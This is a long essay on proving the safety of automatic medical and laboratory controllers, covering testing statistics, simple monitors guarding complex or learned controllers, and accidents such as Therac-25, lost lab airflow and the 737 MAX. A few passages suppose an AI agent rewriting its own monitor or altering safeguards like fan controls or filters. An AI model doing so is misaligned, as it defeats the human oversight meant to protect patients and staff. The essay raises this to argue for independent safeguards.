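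John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby note that the experiments also found considerable benefits, on average, from adding a second program, but the size of the benefit in any one system is hard to establish.

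For a system with one complex channel and one very simple one, Littlewood and Rushby propose an approximate upper bound of

C + P(A) × P(B).

C is the probability of a cause that defeats both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. P(A) is the probability that the complex channel fails on demand, and P(B) is the probability that the simple channel contains any dangerous design flaw. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit that UK nuclear assessors use. If P(A) and P(B) are both 1 in 1,000, the bound is 11 in a million. Making P(A) and P(B) ten times smaller lowers the bound only to about 10 in a million, because C stays the same.

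### What testing can prove

Testing a machine many times without a failure is good evidence only that its failure rate is below some limit. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p shows that, after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

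In the ventilator example, 300 successful trials of the hard limit would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. Engineers can run these in an afternoon by deliberately sending dangerous commands to the device. Showing that the controller gives fewer than one dangerous command per 10,000 patient-days takes 30,000 patient-days without one, which 1,000 ventilators could supply in a month. Those ventilators would have to run for 30 million patient-days, or 82 years, without a death to demonstrate the final figure directly.

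Testing each part separately and multiplying the failure rates works only if the parts fail independently. In the ventilator example, a dangerous command and a failed limit should coincide once per million patient-days. Confirming that rate by observation would take about three million patient-days with no such coincidence. Deliberately introducing faults is faster, but it tests only the faults that somebody thought of.

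Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, described the same problem for aircraft in 1993. If software has a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By extrapolation, 23 fixes would have brought it to the aircraft standard, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. They accept that testing can work for slow systems. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days are enough. Testers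 may therefore be able to verify a simple safeguard that seldom acts to a standard they could never verify for a continuous controller.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. On their model, someone with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for a time t without failing should believe it has an even chance of failing within a further time t. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds that the program will survive the next thousand, and are very little evidence about the next million.

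Someone who strongly believes in the program before the test can reasonably still do so afterward, but their confidence comes mainly from that prior belief rather than from the test. A manufacturer's good record only weakly supports such a belief. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers now let engineers simulate enormous amounts of testing, but point out that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and its judgement of a correct result can be trusted. A computer could run 30 million patient-days on simulated patients, but if no simulated patient ever traps air in the lungs, the controller is never tested against that danger. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set one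 numerical limit for all software, since what testers can prove depends on the system and the available evidence.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### A learned controller and unfamiliar patients

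Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's measured reliability applies only to the environment in which it was measured, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for a different environment. This matters most for a learned controller, because engineers have to establish its behaviour mainly by testing.

Suppose a trial records 30,000 patient-days without a dangerous command, which supports a rate below 1 in 10,000. Only 30 of those days involved patients with severe asthma. For those days, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/30, so the trial is compatible with a dangerous command on almost one asthma day in ten. If the controller moves to a specialist unit where severe asthma accounts for 5% of patient-days, the trial cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous command in 200 patient-days. That is 50 times the limit in the trial report, even though the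 controller is unchanged and the statistics were correct.

A bigger trial helps only if it includes more of the unusual patients. Engineers also can't safely infer how the system will treat those patients by testing it on milder and more extreme cases. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software has no such continuity. A specific combination of inputs can make it fail even when values on either side cause no failure.

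The failure rate has to be estimated again after every update. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a corrected program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the correction. A manufacturer that retrains its model every month would need about 1,000 ventilators in use to collect 30,000 patient-days on one version.

### Guarding the controller instead of trusting it

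Many safety engineers reply that nobody needs to prove such things about the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical components require near-complete understanding, which is infeasible for machine learning. They would surround the AI with simpler systems, some conventionally engineered to a high standard, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible. One such guard is a hard limit on the output. Another is a monitor, a small separate program or circuit that checks one safety property and steps in when the controller violates it.

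Pairing a complex system with a simpler backup is older than modern AI. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show only that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. A much simpler hardwired system can also shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby add that some pacemakers and defibrillators have a purely hardware backup.

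Littlewood and Rushby's mathematics explains why a simple monitor helps. A small monitor either has a dangerous design flaw or does not, and they assume the worst, that a flawed monitor misses every dangerous command. The rate of missed commands is then at most the controller's rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the probability that the monitor is flawed. The two can be multiplied because the flaw is present or absent before any patient arrives, so a difficult patient cannot make it more likely. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues multiply this way only when one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

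In the ventilator example, a controller that gives one dangerous command per 10,000 patient-days and a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed again give one death per 10 million patient-days, even without help from staff. The AI's own failure rate only has to be one that a trial can support. But the combined death rate is an average over two very different cases. Most probably the monitor is sound and nobody dies this way. If it is flawed, every copy has the same flaw, and on the worst-case assumption none of them stops a dangerous command.

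The reply works best where an engineer can describe the danger briefly and a safe state exists. A laboratory's hardwired fan interlock fits because it works the same way whatever slowed the exhaust. A drug pump also fits if there is a maximum dose that could not harm any patient, because the limit then holds even if every command from the AI is wrong.

Protecting a ventilated patient's oxygen supply is harder, because a concentration that is ample for one patient can kill another and the ventilator can't simply switch off when something goes wrong. A monitor adds little protection if it reads the same finger clip as the controller. If the clip gives both a false reading once in 100,000 patient-days, that alone causes a hundred times as many deaths as all the other causes in the calculation combined, however carefully engineers have verified the monitor.

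A monitor can also do harm while working as designed. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, when an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled faster than its designers had thought plausible. A monitor classified the readings as a fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A medical monitor that rejects implausible blood pressures could similarly stop a vasopressor when a patient's pressure really is collapsing.

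AI agents make this approach even harder to apply. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) notes that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents. Checking them may require more AI, which brings back the problem the monitor was meant to avoid. The paper also calls the alignment of opaque AI systems an intractable problem. That view is contested, but the case for external guards does not depend on it.

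For a laboratory agent, it is still easier to check that air flows inwards than that a change to the alarm limits is sensible. Even for the simple airflow check, Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication is valid only if any flaws in the monitor were there from the start. If the agent can rewrite the monitor, a flaw can appear at the same moment as the dangerous command, and the proof covers only the original program.

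## What accident investigations found

Risk calculations omit faults that nobody thought of, and investigators first discover many of these when they reconstruct an accident. None of the accidents below involved a learned controller or an AI agent. They are evidence about ordinary faults in automatic equipment and about which safeguards still work when a controller malfunctions.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. They reported that three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications.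 They also reported that a fourth died of her cancer, but that the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement.

The machine fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine raised the beam current about a hundredfold and aimed the beam at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter weakened the X-rays and evened them out. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

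An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

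On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, moved the cursor back up, corrected it to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correct prescription, so she started the beam.

The software had already begun to set the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for prescription changes throughout that time, but a misplaced instruction cleared a flag after the first short delay, and the checking stopped. Another part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam therefore kept its X-ray settings while the turntable was set for electrons, and the software apparently did not compare the two.

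The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading of 6 units of radiation out of 202. The true dose was so high that it had saturated the sensors, which then gave a low reading. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

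Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly, and AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Operators therefore became more likely to trigger it as they gained experience.

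The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different programming error. During setup, the software checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero. The program added one to this number on each pass through a loop that ran several hundred times. The number occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a value above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, so the software skipped the check. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a lamp at the patient.

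| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| Yakima, December 1985 | No figure, but well below the 1987 dose | Minor disability after surgery |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died after five months |
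| Tyler, April 1986 | More than 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died after about three months, already terminally ill |

The dose estimates are rough, because clinics that simulated the faults got very different results. Leveson and Turner could not determine which errors caused the first three overdoses, although they think software probably caused the one in Hamilton.

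AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, even though its engineers could not make the switch fail. It modified the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four of the six overdoses happened after that. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, staff ruled out the machine partly because of AECL's figure. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

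A consultant, the Canadian regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer had all asked for an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one at the time. After the Tyler overdoses, AECL first had hospitals remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that AECL's letter to hospitals described neither the defect nor the danger. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final repair plan, in July 1987, included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable.

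Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler overdoses, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen, which triggered the same software error. Unlike the Tyler machine, the Therac-20 still had hardware protective circuits, and they had kept the beam off every time. The two models differed in other ways, but this is a clear demonstration that a hardwired interlock can prevent an overdose when software fails.

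The staff were a much weaker safeguard. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was almost impossible, and that she had stopped paying much attention to malfunctions.

### Two laboratories that lost their airflow

Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) has BSL-3 and BSL-4 rooms in one building. On 21 March 2016, a single faulty part stopped the rooms' exhaust fans. BU Today's *NEIDL Ventilation Monitoring Was Temporarily Halted* (2016) gives the university's account, based on information from university officials and a draft report by Merrick & Company, an engineering firm the university hired.

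At 8 p.m. a fibre-optic module in a network switch failed, and the control centre could no longer monitor the building automation system. The failure also caused a broadcast storm, a continuous stream of data that floods every device on a network. The control panels could not communicate properly and malfunctioned, and the exhaust fans stopped.

Pressure in the BSL-3 rooms became positive, so unfiltered air flowed out. In the BSL-4 rooms, pressure was positive only for moments. BU Today reports that each BSL-4 room had a dedicated controller with its own pressure monitors, and that these controllers closed the isolation dampers in response to the fan failure. This kept the rooms airtight even though the network was useless.

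Staff had identified the switch as the likely cause by 9:30 p.m. When they replaced the faulty component at 11:58 p.m., the BSL-3 exhaust fans had been off for almost four hours. Full control returned at 4:45 the next morning.

Nobody was doing research in either type of laboratory. The BSL-3 laboratories, used mainly to study tuberculosis, were closed and decontaminated, with their microbes locked in freezers. The BSL-4 laboratories had not yet received final approval to open. University officials said that the redundant safety systems had worked and that the public was never at risk.

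That is a fair description of the BSL-4 dampers, but in the BSL-3 rooms containment by air pressure had failed, and there was no danger mainly because the rooms were not in use. On a working day, safety would have depended on two things the malfunction did not test: the filtered cabinets in which staff handle microbes, and staff responding to the local pressure monitors by putting everything away.

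Merrick's draft suggested a hardwired interlock between the exhaust and supply fans. An interlock in the automation software might well have failed along with the control panels. Similarly, an AI agent with network access could stop the exhaust fans, as the broadcast storm did, but a room controller that doesn't accept network commands would still close the dampers.

Nine years earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had lost airflow in a new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, treated it as one of three recent incidents that high-containment laboratories should learn from.

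Relias Media's *Is it safe?* (2008) summarises GAO's findings. Construction workers on a neighbouring site had cut a buried grounding cable, and the building's managers had not noticed. When lightning struck in June 2007, both main and backup power failed. Batteries kept the emergency lights and lifts going, but the negative-pressure system shut down. The CDC told GAO that the laboratory was not yet fully operational and contained no live agents.

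Tradeline (2007), a trade publication, gives a different date and reports that the BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories were in use. GAO's account is probably more reliable on that point because it comes from an official inquiry, although GAO relied on what the CDC told it. Tradeline adds that tripped breakers kept the generators from starting and that the CDC found no fault in the backup supply. A routine generator test might therefore have missed the problem, because the missing cable mattered only when lightning struck.

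In its public statement, the CDC (2007) described a power surge, a tripped circuit breaker and a 60-minute outage, and said the outage put nobody at risk. It did not mention the loss of negative pressure.

The power outage in Atlanta may have been less dangerous to containment than the network fault in Boston. The outage would have stopped the supply fans as well as the exhaust, so no fan would have been pushing air out of the rooms. In Boston, the positive pressure suggests that air was still coming in after the exhaust had stopped. A partial failure can therefore be worse than a complete one, and a wrong command is likely to cause a partial failure.

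### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, air from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, carried anthrax bacteria to people outside, and at least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south along the same line, farm animals had died of anthrax. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Autopsies also pointed to inhaled anthrax. Together, these findings are strong evidence that spores escaped into the air from the plant, but they do not show what went wrong inside.

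The usual explanation is a missing exhaust filter, and the evidence for it is testimony. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note, a supervisor failed to copy the note into the logbook, the next shift started the machinery, and several hours passed before anyone noticed. Alibek was not at the plant and was repeating what colleagues had told him. He also dated the mistake to the last Friday in March, three days before the date that the wind and the victims' movements suggest. The Russian authorities have published no engineering investigation that could settle the matter.

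If Alibek's account is right, someone removed a safeguard that no controller could have switched off. The plant was drying anthrax spores for weapons, so much more material could escape than an ordinary research laboratory would handle.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automatic functions have killed many more people in aviation than in either of the fields above. The 737 MAX airliner had a function called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not use machine learning.

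In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but their report of the problem did not mention that step. The next morning, another crew flying the same aircraft countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times but did not switch off the motor. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

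An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after one of its sensors also gave a false reading. This crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. When electric power to the motor returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for both crashes to 346.

Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how many other alarms a bad sensor would set off at the same time. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counteract.

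The case is a reason not to assume a known success rate for staff who are meant to step in when a medical device fails. Pilots saved one of the three flights on which MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading. They train for emergencies and were already at the controls, whereas a nurse may be in another room.

### Causes of 34 control-system failures

These famous accidents might not be typical. *Out of control* (2003), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviewed a larger set of mostly less famous failures. The numbers of incidents below are calculated from the shares by primary cause in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

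| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification describes what a system must do, including what it must do when something fails. By this count, 65% of the incidents had a primary cause that was present before the equipment entered normal service. Leveson and Turner likewise say that the Therac-25 was unusual because programming errors played a part. In most computer-related accidents, they say, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were incomplete. MCAS fits that description, since it worked as designed on a false sensor reading.

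If the same is true of AI, better tests of whether a learned controller meets its specification would solve only part of the problem. The asthma patient in the first section died because nobody had specified what the ventilator should do when faster breathing made carbon dioxide rise. Changes after commissioning, the second-largest group, would include every update to a learned model.

The percentages are imprecise. Even if HSE had picked its incidents at random, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of between about 27% and 61%. The analysis also dates from 1995, although HSE considered its lessons still valid in 2003. Leveson and Turner warn that assigning an accident a single cause is usually a serious mistake. The Tyler deaths, for example, could count as a failure of specification because AECL left out the interlocks, or as a failure of implementation because of the misplaced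 instruction.

### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, the safeguard failed because it depended on something the fault had already disabled. The Therac-25's software both controlled the machine and served as its main safeguard. The radiation that harmed the patients also saturated the sensors that should have detected it. In Boston, the same network carried the commands to the fans and the data staff used to monitor them. In Atlanta, one cut cable left both power supplies exposed to the same lightning.

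The safeguards that worked were separate from the fault: the Therac-20's protective circuits, the dampers in Boston and the switch that disconnected the 737's motor. All three involved hardware, and Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Hardware alone is not enough, since the cable in Atlanta and the filter that went missing in Alibek's account were also hardware. It matters more that a safeguard is separate from the fault and that there is some way to notice if the safeguard is gone.

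Early warnings also went unused. A physicist in Marietta asked AECL in 1985 whether the machine could fire an unspread electron beam, and its engineers told him it could not. The first Lion Air crew to face the fault found a way to stop MCAS, but the next crew did not know about it. When many machines run the same software, as in a fleet of ventilators, a longer delay between the first unexplained injury and a warning to other users could mean more deaths.

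None of the controllers in these accidents altered its own safeguards, which an AI agent might do. The accidents are therefore evidence for using separate safeguards against ordinary faults and errors by learned controllers. They are evidence for using such safeguards against a runaway agent only if the agent cannot alter them. An agent that schedules maintenance might be able to alter even a filter.

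### Why these cases do not give a rate

An investigated accident proves that a chain of events can happen, but not how often it does. Estimating that requires the total number of similar failures and the amount of equipment that was running, and neither is available for containment laboratories. In 2007, GAO asked 12 US federal agencies how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the country had, and none knew. GAO reported in 2009 that 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories were registered with the CDC to work with select agents by 2008, up from 415 in 2004. Laboratories that did not handle those agents did not have to register.

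If one of the 1,362 registered laboratories reported a loss of negative pressure in a given year, the apparent rate would be 1 in 1,362. If nine others had the same failure and did not report it, the true rate among registered laboratories would be ten times as high. If several thousand unregistered laboratories had no such failures, the rate across all laboratories would be lower. GAO noted that institutions have reasons not to report mishaps, including bad publicity and the risk of losing research funds.

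At least four of the 11 Therac-25 machines overdosed somebody. Leveson and Turner chose the machine because of its accidents, so its record is weak evidence about radiotherapy machines in general. A good record could also have been misleading. The machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, but by the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose are still compatible with a rate as high as about one overdose in every 170 patients.

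Investigations also tend to miss the cases in which a safeguard works. The fuses on the Chicago machine had been blowing ever since the centre acquired it, but nobody linked this to a dangerous software error until the error had injured patients elsewhere. A collection of famous accidents will therefore make safeguards look less reliable than they are, but it will also understate the number of injuries. Nobody investigated the Marietta overdose carefully at the time, and a GAO study from the same period found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

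Most of these accidents happened before anyone could have put a learned controller or a language model in charge of the equipment, so the absence of AI from them is no evidence that it is safe in such roles.

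## What device reports and recalls show

Investigators reconstruct only a few accidents in detail. For the rest, regulators depend on adverse event reports, which are short notices that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while using it. The FDA receives several hundred thousand a year, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. These reports cover far more equipment than investigations do, but in much less depth, and often nobody has examined the device.

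### How a fault reaches the regulator

Manufacturers in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors, nurses and patients may also report, but few do. Manufacturers supplied 96.6% of the 7.8 million reports that the FDA received between 1997 and 2018.

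In a recall, a company removes or corrects a faulty device. The FDA puts a recall in Class I if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. Class II is for temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. The FDA may publish an early alert before it chooses a class.

Many recalled devices stay in use. A hospital may keep a faulty heart pump running under new instructions, because a patient with heart failure could be worse off without a pump.

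### What a count of reports leaves out

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, track changes over time or compare devices. People report only some events, and some reports contain errors. Often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm, and the database does not record how often people used the device without trouble.

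The FDA counts an event as a death if the person reporting it believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor, so a reported death may have had another cause. The law also allows a company to file the report without admitting that its product contributed. For example, a hospital might report the death of a man with severe pneumonia an hour after his ventilator stopped. He may have died because the ventilator stopped, or because the pneumonia had already damaged his lungs beyond recovery. The manufacturer could look for a fault, but only a minority of devices are ever returned.

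Calculating a death rate requires the number of devices in use as well as a reliable count of deaths. If one pump model has 50 reported failures among 100,000 units in hospitals and another has 10 among 5,000, the second model's reported failure rate is four times as high. Report totals can also miss events, because one report can summarise many of them and the searchable database may omit reports that companies made under special exemptions before June 2019. The FDA publishes those reports separately.

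Publicity can affect the number of reports more than changes to the device itself. Philips sold ventilators and sleep apnoea machines containing a sound-absorbing foam that could crumble into the air the patient breathed. Between 2011 and April 2021, the company sent the FDA 30 reports about the foam, none of which described an injury. It announced a recall in June 2021. By early 2024, the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, including 561 that mentioned a death.

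The foam cannot have become thousands of times more dangerous within three years. The early count was far too low, and the later count of 561 includes deaths that the foam may not have caused. The later count also combines ventilators with sleep apnoea machines, so it can't be used as a figure for life support alone. And because the fault was in a material, the count doesn't measure how often a ventilator's controller malfunctions.

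Reports are much better at revealing that a particular fault exists, how it develops and which safeguard missed it.

### A rate for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body. A nurse normally sets the dose, and most pumps do not adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient. They are still the best-documented automatic equipment in this field, because the FDA reviewed five years of reports on them and cited an estimate of how many were in use.

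From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports on infusion pumps, including insulin pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) lists 14 of these as Class I and 70 as Class II. The problems affected many manufacturers and every type of pump. The FDA accepted that users caused some of the reported events but attributed many to poor design, which can also lead users to make mistakes.

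The most common problems included software defects, confusing screens, and mechanical or electrical failures. Some pumps did not sound an alarm when they should have, and others sounded one when nothing was wrong. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could have programmed 100, and the pump would have delivered ten times the intended dose. If a pump did not clearly show the unit for body weight, a nurse could enter pounds as kilograms, which would more than double any dose based on weight.

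The FDA did not publish the software share of the 87 recalls. Alemzadeh and colleagues attributed almost 23% of US recalls of all kinds of medical devices between 2006 and 2011 to computer-related failures. Those failures include faulty computer hardware, so software alone accounts for a smaller share.

The FDA's letter to pump makers states that about 1% of the 56,000 reports involved a death (FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*), which agrees with the "more than 500 deaths" in Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). That is roughly 100 reported deaths a year. The white paper cites a market estimate of just over two million pumps in US hospitals and other healthcare settings in 2006. Dividing one by the other gives

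100 deaths a year ÷ 2,000,000 pumps = 1 reported death per 20,000 pump-years.

A pump-year is one pump in service for one year. If every pump had run every day, the rate would be one reported death per 7.3 million days of use.

With 500 deaths in the count, chance alone would shift this figure by less than 10%. The unknowns described above affect it far more, as the next table shows with illustrative shares.

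| Assumption | Pump-years per death caused by a pump |
|---|---|
| Pumps caused every reported death, and no death went unreported | 20,000 |
| Pumps caused 1 in 10 of the reported deaths, and no death went unreported | 200,000 |
| Pumps caused every reported death, but 9 in 10 such deaths went unreported | 2,000 |

The reports also include pumps that people use at home, while the two million covers only pumps in healthcare settings, so the calculation may overstate the rate. Many hospital pumps spend much of the year in a storeroom, so the rate per day of use is higher than the rate per day of ownership.

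The true rate could therefore easily be ten times higher or lower than one in 20,000. That figure also applies to pumps that people mostly programmed by hand. A closed-loop pump would avoid some typing errors but would add the risk of acting on a bad sensor reading.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors show how much harm a faulty sensor can do. People with diabetes wear the sensor on the arm, and it sends glucose readings to a phone or reader. Some also connect it to an insulin pump.

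In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its glucose sensors were reading too low. Someone who trusts such a reading may eat sugar they do not need, or delay or skip a dose of insulin. A closed-loop controller given the same reading would cut insulin delivery. In either case glucose rises, and a person who goes without insulin for too long can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

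An ordinary blood glucose meter would help here because it measures glucose separately from the sensor. The FDA advised patients to rely on one whenever the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms. A maximum insulin dose, one of the most obvious hard limits for a pump, would not prevent this harm, which comes from too little insulin.

According to the FDA, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 14 November 2025. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* updates the count to 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026, and puts the recall in the most serious class. The extra 124 injuries may have happened after the first count, or publicity may have led people to recognise and report earlier ones.

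The company traced the low readings to a manufacturing problem, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*, so this was an ordinary fault in automatic equipment and did not involve AI. The FDA describes the danger as patients making decisions based on the readings. It does not say how many people, if any, were harmed because an automatic pump acted on them.

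About three million of the affected sensors went to customers in the United States, and all seven deaths happened elsewhere. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports about 60 serious injuries in the US, or about one for every 50,000 sensors. This rate understates the risk from a sensor that gives falsely low readings, because the three million include sensors that worked normally and sensors that were still unused.

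The absence of US deaths is weak evidence that patients there were better protected. Outside the United States, there were about 676 serious injuries and seven deaths, or roughly one death per 100 injuries. At that ratio, 60 injuries would be accompanied by 0.6 deaths on average, with a better than even chance of none.

### Five faults in one heart-pump controller

The Impella is a small pump that doctors insert into the heart when the heart cannot pump enough blood by itself. A bedside console, the Automated Impella Controller, runs the pump and monitors it for alarms. Its manufacturer, Abiomed, belongs to Johnson & Johnson. The notices about this controller are unusually informative because they describe both hardware and software faults in the same life-support machine.

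The clearest software fault is in the function that a heart pump controller uses to calculate the pressure in the heart's main pumping chamber. An error forces the controller to restart if the patient's own heart has produced almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes, the pressure in that chamber then changes suddenly, and the pump is running above a certain level of support. According to the FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, the screen goes black without any further alert, the pump stops, and blood may flow backwards through it. The pump can take up to 75 seconds to return to its earlier level of support.

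By 27 April 2026, Abiomed had reported two serious injuries and one death associated with this error. The patients at risk are those who depend on the pump most, because their own hearts hardly produce a pulse. Testing could easily miss the error, since it would not appear if each simulated patient were run for only an hour.

According to the FDA's notice, replacing the controller does not help because every controller runs the same software, so the restart would happen again. If the patient is also connected to a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body, doctors can avoid the error by running the Impella at a lower level. Patients without that second machine have no other mechanical support while the pump restarts.

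A spare console does help if a part in the purge pressure sensor fails, a fault Johnson & Johnson warned about in August 2026. The purge system sends fluid through the pump to keep blood out of its motor, and when the part fails, the console may not recognise the cassette that supplies the fluid. MedTech Dive reports that the company told staff to reinsert the purge disc and, if the alarm continued, to switch to a backup console. Switching works because the same part is unlikely to fail in two consoles at once. The software error is a common-cause failure, since the spare console has the same flaw.

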